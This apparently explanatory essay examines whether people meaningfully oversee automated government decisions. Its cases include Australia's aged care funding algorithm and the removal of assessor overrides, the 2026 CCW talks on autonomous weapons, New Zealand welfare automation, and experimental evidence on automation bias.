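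The government has promised to automate only "straightforward" decisions, to tell people when it has done so and to have a person review any decision they challenge. CCS Disability Action, which supports and campaigns for disabled people, objects that the ministry decides what is straightforward. The standard that guards against bias and error is also a ministry document, which officials can rewrite without asking Parliament. This is a serious weakness in the Act, which gives the ministry the authority that a classifier would otherwise lack but leaves the ministry to decide which cases need a person.

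CCS Disability Action's argument about money is weaker. The government expected to pay NZ$55 million less in benefits over four years, and the charity concludes that automation must affect who gets paid. It probably will, but the saving could come from stopping payments to people who do not qualify or from refusing people who do. The government could show which by publishing how many automated refusals people challenge and how many of those its staff reverse.

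CCS Disability Action also contrasts New Zealand with the EU, where AI that decides welfare eligibility is classed as high-risk. But the organisation describes the ministry's technology as fixed rules applied to existing data, and the EU's AI Act does not generally cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the more relevant protection, since it applies to automated decisions whether or not they use AI. An EU country's parliament could still authorise a similar scheme if it put suitable safeguards into the law.

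The New Zealand Law Society would keep "black box" systems out of decisions on benefit entitlements. The ministry's use of fixed rules partly meets that concern, provided the ministry publishes them, because fixed rules are easier to inspect than a learned model. Fixed rules are less helpful to someone with a fluctuating illness that none of them describes.

### The 2026 text on autonomous weapons

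The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have instead discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement.

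The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the group's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that only recommends names seems to fall outside the definition if an officer has to order each strike, even if he spends only 20 seconds on each name. But Sari points out that the definition depends on what the components can do together, so a database might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it *could* supply targets to one.

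According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have selected and a category within which the system itself determines which objects to attack. A weapon given the category "tanks" still falls within the definition, because the system must determine which objects are tanks.

The elements require human judgement, but mostly about an operation as a whole. *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon. It also required a person to assess the legal obligations. An officer could apparently satisfy most of this by authorising attacks on tanks in one valley for six hours, without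 anyone having to look at each tank.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these measures and to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". In the final days, the chair and Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgement", which leaves open whether the control must be human. Türkiye added that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

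Before the text was adopted, the chair also removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped ethical considerations and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes these cuts to states including Russia and the United States. According to the chair, the text kept the requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. This requirement may serve some of the same purposes as the deleted passages.

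### The Red Cross proposals

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect a target profile, a set of features such as the shape and heat of a tank. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning weapons whose target profile represents a person, and any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

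The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. An officer who authorises a six-hour operation cannot know who will surrender during it. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons.

For attacks on objects, it proposed a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, which can change quickly. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Tanks are a much safer category for a machine because their status seldom changes between the officer's decision and the strike, though the officer would still have to consider who might be nearby.

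If being killed by a machine's decision is an affront to dignity, it is hard to see why it would be less of one for a tank's crew than for a soldier on foot. The ICRC's argument about risk better explains why tanks and people might be treated differently, since sensors can recognise a tank more reliably than they can recognise a civilian or a surrender. But that argument faces the same objection as the argument from better judgement. If sensors became good at recognising surrender, the case for a complete ban would be weaker, although the worry about police and criminal use would remain.

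Russia thinks autonomous weapons offer large advantages for complying with humanitarian law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate accepted that human control is important but said each state should choose its own form of control. That would let a state describe almost any arrangement as human control.

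### The November 2026 conference

A conference of the treaty's parties then had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. In September 2025, 42 countries had called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. In November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service JURIST says that this total includes states that were only open to negotiating.

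| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Led the call for a binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
| Wanted a new mandate with broad or mutual agreement, without calling for a treaty in their September statements | China and the United Kingdom |
| Preferred voluntary norms | United States |
| Held that existing humanitarian law is enough | Russia |
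| Opposed using the experts' work as a basis for a binding instrument | Türkiye |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

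On 21 November the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Swiss view has some merit because the experts now have to draft an instrument, but Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming binding.

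These talks may not cover systems that only recommend targets. Guyot and Moyes want states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until there are rules, and would then forbid armies to use it as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. A court would find that ban hard to apply because it would have to determine how much each analyst had relied on the system. Wider talks on military AI also face opposition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against a UN resolution to hold a three-day exchange of views in 2026.

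ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Løvold thinks states that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after states in the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. Most states joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

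## Whether human reviewers actually exercise judgement

An institution can require a person to make a decision without letting that person exercise judgement. Staff in Australia's reformed disability scheme will approve budgets they cannot alter, and Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. Whether reviewers exercise judgement therefore depends largely on what the institution asks them to do and what it lets them change.

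### Four jobs for a person

| Arrangement | What the person does | What she can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters data | Answers the system's questions about a case | The answers | An assessor who interviews an applicant for home care |
| Confirms a result | Checks the output and approves it | Only whether it goes ahead | An officer who checks that a target is a man |
| May override | Starts from the result and can replace it | The result | An immigration officer who can release someone whom software recommends detaining |
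| Decides afresh | Weighs the evidence without being bound by the result | Everything the law leaves open | A second examiner who rereads a benefits file |

Entering data can take skill. An assessor choosing between "needs some help" and "needs a lot of help" has to interpret what she sees, and a claimant may understate his needs out of pride. But she judges each item separately, and the formula then calculates the overall result from her answers.

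To judge the result itself, a reviewer needs enough time, information beyond the score, and the authority to change the outcome. Nobody can weigh a 40-page medical file in two minutes, and someone who sees only "0.83" can do little except agree with it. Disagreeing also must not make more work or trouble for her than agreeing does. If a manager asks her to explain every override but never asks about the results she accepts, accepting is easier, even if nobody has told her to do it.

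### Australia's assessment tool for home care

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, subsidises care at home for older people. An assessor interviews the applicant and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that can draw on 11 clinically validated tests. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another determines how urgently the person needs a place. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

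The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes a funding algorithm with three layers. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how well her present help meets her needs, so it can distinguish between two women who both need help to shower when only one has a daughter who provides it. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

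The assessor can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If an assessor writes that a man's wife, who does all his care, is waiting for heart surgery, the note could shape how he spends his funding, but it cannot affect how much he gets unless a scored question captures the same fact. About 24 per cent of assessments take place over the phone, where the assessor does not see the home.

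Assessors could override the algorithm during its trials. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department issued a new manual that limited overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. For continuing support at home, assessors had to accept the funding level the algorithm set. The override button stayed in the software, and assessors still had to give a reason for using it. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but it planned to monitor the button's use and raise improper overrides with assessment organisations, whose main customer it was, as part of managing their contracts.

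In the papers prepared for that week, the department anticipated the objection "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and suggested replying that assessors use clinical judgement when they complete the questionnaire. At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. An official, Julia Atkinson, answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and to say that the answers accurately represent the person. This role combines data entry with confirmation, so the delegate can catch mistakes in the answers but has no check on what the formula does with them.

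Barring assessors from changing a result may also hide their discretion. An assessor who thinks a result is too low can no longer change it openly and give a reason, but she can still revise a borderline answer about bathing. Sometimes that will be an honest correction. When it isn't, the department's records will show that the claimant needs more help with bathing, but not that the assessor disagreed with the formula.

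### The government's case for removing the override

Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told the senators that the old system had let people with similar needs receive very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, between 20 and 25 per cent of the old home care packages were approved at the highest level, but the share was as high as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Pugh also argued that some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds. The unspent funds are weaker evidence, since people may be unable to find a carer or may be saving the money for a crisis.

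Money for aged care is limited, so an assessor who generously moves a client up a level leaves less for others. This is a serious argument for rules, and it resembles Endicott's point about tax collectors. But a formula that underestimates the needs of people with dementia will do so everywhere it is used.

The department could have pursued consistency without forbidding overrides. It already had software that recorded overrides and a plan to monitor them, so it could have compared assessors and questioned any who overrode the result unusually often. Engineers would also have learned from the assessors' reasons where the formula was going wrong. At the hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

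The algorithm had considerable evidence behind it, but the department collected much of that evidence for a different arrangement. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data and considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. It was not asked whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence or depression scales, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them, so the trial had at most about 660 people on each.

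Aged Care Guide reports a claim from a parliamentary hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The 2023 trial appears to contradict the literal claim, but it may be true that nobody had tested the final algorithm with binding results. The department later adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. This addresses some concerns about sample size but doesn't show what happens to people when no assessor can intervene.

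Experts outside the department also criticised the tool. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Its stronger complaint is that no study shows how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the finished system was a fundamental betrayal of what the group had meant to build.

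### Whether the law had to change

The department said it had clear legal advice. Under the Aged Care Act, a delegate must classify people by the criteria in the rules, and the department held that rule 81-10 does not allow any level other than the one the algorithm produces. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overriding. He sits on the Senate committee that examines such rules, and said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would prevent assessors from changing a result.

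Both may be right about the text. A rule that places everyone with certain answers at level 4 prevents a delegate from choosing level 5, even if the word "override" never appears in it. If the department's reading is correct, a more lenient manual would not have been enough to restore judgement, because the delegate would have lacked the authority to exercise it. It would also mean that Parliament's committee could approve the rule without noticing that it removed the delegate's discretion.

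### Requests for review

An older person has 28 days after receiving a decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Officials told the Senate hearing that they had registered about 800 requests since November and finalised 181. They changed the decision in 24 of the finalised cases, or 13 per cent.

| Outcome, as reported by Aged Care Guide | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
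| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers had changed 24 per cent of all these decisions, but 59 per cent of those on which they ruled. The second figure is the better guide to how often a proper review changed a decision. Neither figure is an error rate for the algorithm, since the people who ask for a review are not a typical sample. Nobody has published why 215 people withdrew. Some may have become discouraged, and others may have received a new assessment. A reviewer bound by the same rules could change a result only by correcting the interview answers, so the reversals may reflect problems with the interviews more than with the formula.

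By July, Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* put the number of requests at more than 1,000. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

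### The Senate's bill and the government's route

In June the government began a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that human oversight would not be part of it. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, then introduced a bill to restore the override. The Senate passed it on 2 July, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Wallace's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* lists the Greens, Pocock and One Nation among the bill's supporters. The governing Labor Party voted against it and has enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives.

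The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, conceded that officials would be able to review decisions in extenuating circumstances. He also told parliament that the system contained no artificial intelligence. He has a good case on the usual meaning of the term, since the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes a "rules-based algorithm". But older people were complaining that nobody could change the result, a fault that a paper form with a fixed scoring table could also have had.

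The government had meanwhile made an exception for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to walk, speak and swallow within a few years. It also introduced a temporary arrangement for double assessments. Ruston told Aged Care Insite that these measures proved her point: "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a formula can work for most people and fail badly for a few, just as a rule against vehicles in the park works until an ambulance needs to get in. The exception shows the limits of repairing such a formula one diagnosis at a time. Motor neurone disease has campaigners and a name that can be written into a regulation, but the situation of the man whose wife is about to go into hospital has neither.

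### The reports of October and November 2026

The Ombudsman published his findings on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that had used automated income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients. One was for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

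The Ombudsman described the tool as a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The email acknowledged that the published rules covered the first two layers of the algorithm but omitted the equations for the third. The Ombudsman was describing what outsiders could see, while the official's claim assumed that the department would give experts access. On 6 October the department published more information about the funding algorithm, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce a result.

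His investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. He recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government's route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

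In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) says the report found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and nursing homes too early. Yesil, a doctor, rightly adds that an override would not fix the flaws that produced the wrong results. But it would let an assessor correct a result before it took effect, whereas the government's route, a later review for exceptional circumstances, would depend on someone recognising the mistake and pursuing it.

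### How software narrows a choice without making it

Software can limit judgement even where the law leaves the decision to a person. Examiners of US disability claims have had to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five steps of the legal test and produces a written explanation of the decision. The examiner still decides whether the claimant is disabled, but eCAT determines the order in which she considers the questions, which issues she must address before continuing, and what the finished explanation looks like.

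Much of this is helpful. A tired examiner who forgets to consider a claimant's past work gets a prompt, and a colleague who checks the file can see how she reached each finding. But an examiner may overlook facts that no prompt covers. Dana's claim depends on her missing four unpredictable days of work a month. If the screen only has fields for how many pounds Dana can lift and how many hours she can stand, the examiner must decide on her own that attendance matters and find somewhere to record it. She is free to do so, but she can complete every required field without mentioning attendance.

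The recommendations that software can make can affect decisions more than the factors it assesses. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Risk Classification Assessment to advise officers whether to detain people while their deportation cases continue, based on whether they are likely to abscond or endanger the public. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the tool's option to recommend release in 2017. Officers could still release people, but doing so now always meant departing from the software's advice, even when it rated the person as low risk.

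The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, who sued ICE in 2020, calculated that from 2013 to June 2017, officers in ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the tool rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, they released about 3 per cent.

The change in the software cannot explain all of that. In January 2017 President Trump had ordered immigration agencies to detain more people, so officers would have known what their superiors wanted even without the software. The figures also cover only one office. But if the software had no influence, ICE would have had little reason to change it. The power to override the software gives detained people very little protection when officers almost never use it.

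Software can act before officials have a chance to use the discretion the law gives them, as happened in Australia. A 2022 change to welfare law gave officials there more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system, which went on wrongly stopping payments for more than two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated why the department that had developed the new law never built it into its own policies and processes.

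### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After a run of correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
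|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. They could see the image itself, which gave them more information than a delegate has when she sees a funding level. Radiologists also disagree about such categories when no computer is involved, so the suggestions did not cause every mistake.

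In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment closer to targeting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make some overseers worse. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and soldiers might behave differently.

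Experiments do not always find automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. They may have been unusually careful, because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

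Overseers may also fail to notice that a system is unfair. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. An overseer who sees one application at a time has little chance of spotting a pattern that shows only across hundreds, so the fault seems to lie more in the job than in the people doing it.

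The most encouraging evidence comes from call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers could see the caller's account and the family's records, and they were allowed to disagree with the score.

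### When overrides make decisions worse

Reviewers who do use their authority can use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studies American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It estimates that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

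This supports the Australian government's worry about discretion, since an older person cannot choose which kind of assessor they get. It is also a reason not to ban overrides completely, because a ban would stop assessors who see what the formula misses as well as those who are guessing. An agency that recorded overrides and followed up the results might learn to distinguish the two groups.

Errors are easier to measure in bail decisions than in home care assessments. A court can count the defendants who fail to appear or are arrested again, at least among those whom judges release. Nobody has an equally plain measure of whether a widow needed level 4 or level 5 care. When an assessor's answer differs from an algorithm's, a researcher cannot conclude from the difference alone that either is wrong.

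### Appeals against removed posts

Platforms mostly apply human judgement after they have acted, when a user complains. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users in the EU had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million (about 30 per cent). The reversals are some evidence that people read the complaints. But the figure covers every kind of rule, from spam to hate speech, and a second piece of software may have made some of the reversals, with staff supervising at a distance.

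Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that the company set up to review some of its decisions, show what reviewers can find when they have more time. Users sent the Board more than a million appeals in 2021. It shortlisted 130 cases, and when Meta looked at those posts again, it admitted that 51 of its decisions had been wrong under its own rules, even though its normal process had already finished. The Board published full rulings in 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. It picks difficult and important cases, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary removals.

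Appeals can also give reviewers facts that the classifier did not have. The Board reported that users appealed against more than seven million removals under Meta's hate speech rules in February 2024. Eight in ten used an option to add context. About a third of those said that the post was a joke, and a fifth said that they had meant to raise awareness. Satire and counter-speech are the uses most often missed from text alone. Some users were surely lying, but a reviewer who reads the explanation can at least check it against the account. A reviewer who has only the post and a few seconds to read it does the same task as the classifier with the same information.

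### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely notice unfairness. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because they let an agency adopt a system that would otherwise look too risky by promising that a person will check it. When the system fails, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought it.

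The first half of the argument seems overstated, since workers in Allegheny County who had good information did catch errors. The second half doesn't depend on the first, because even an attentive reviewer can lend respectability to a formula she would never have chosen. The Australian department used its assessors in this way. In the same talking points, it answered doubts about the algorithm by praising the assessors' clinical judgement and told them they could not use that judgement to change the result.

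Before a system goes into use, Green would require agencies to give the public evidence that an algorithm suits the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works. Such tests take time, during which the old system's injustices continue, and Pugh could fairly reply that people in some parts of Australia had waited long enough for equal treatment. But part of the test would have taken little effort. Assessors could still override the algorithm during the trials, so the department could have sent a few hundred of the overridden cases to independent clinicians, without saying which result came from the assessor and which from the algorithm, and counted how often the clinicians agreed with the assessor.
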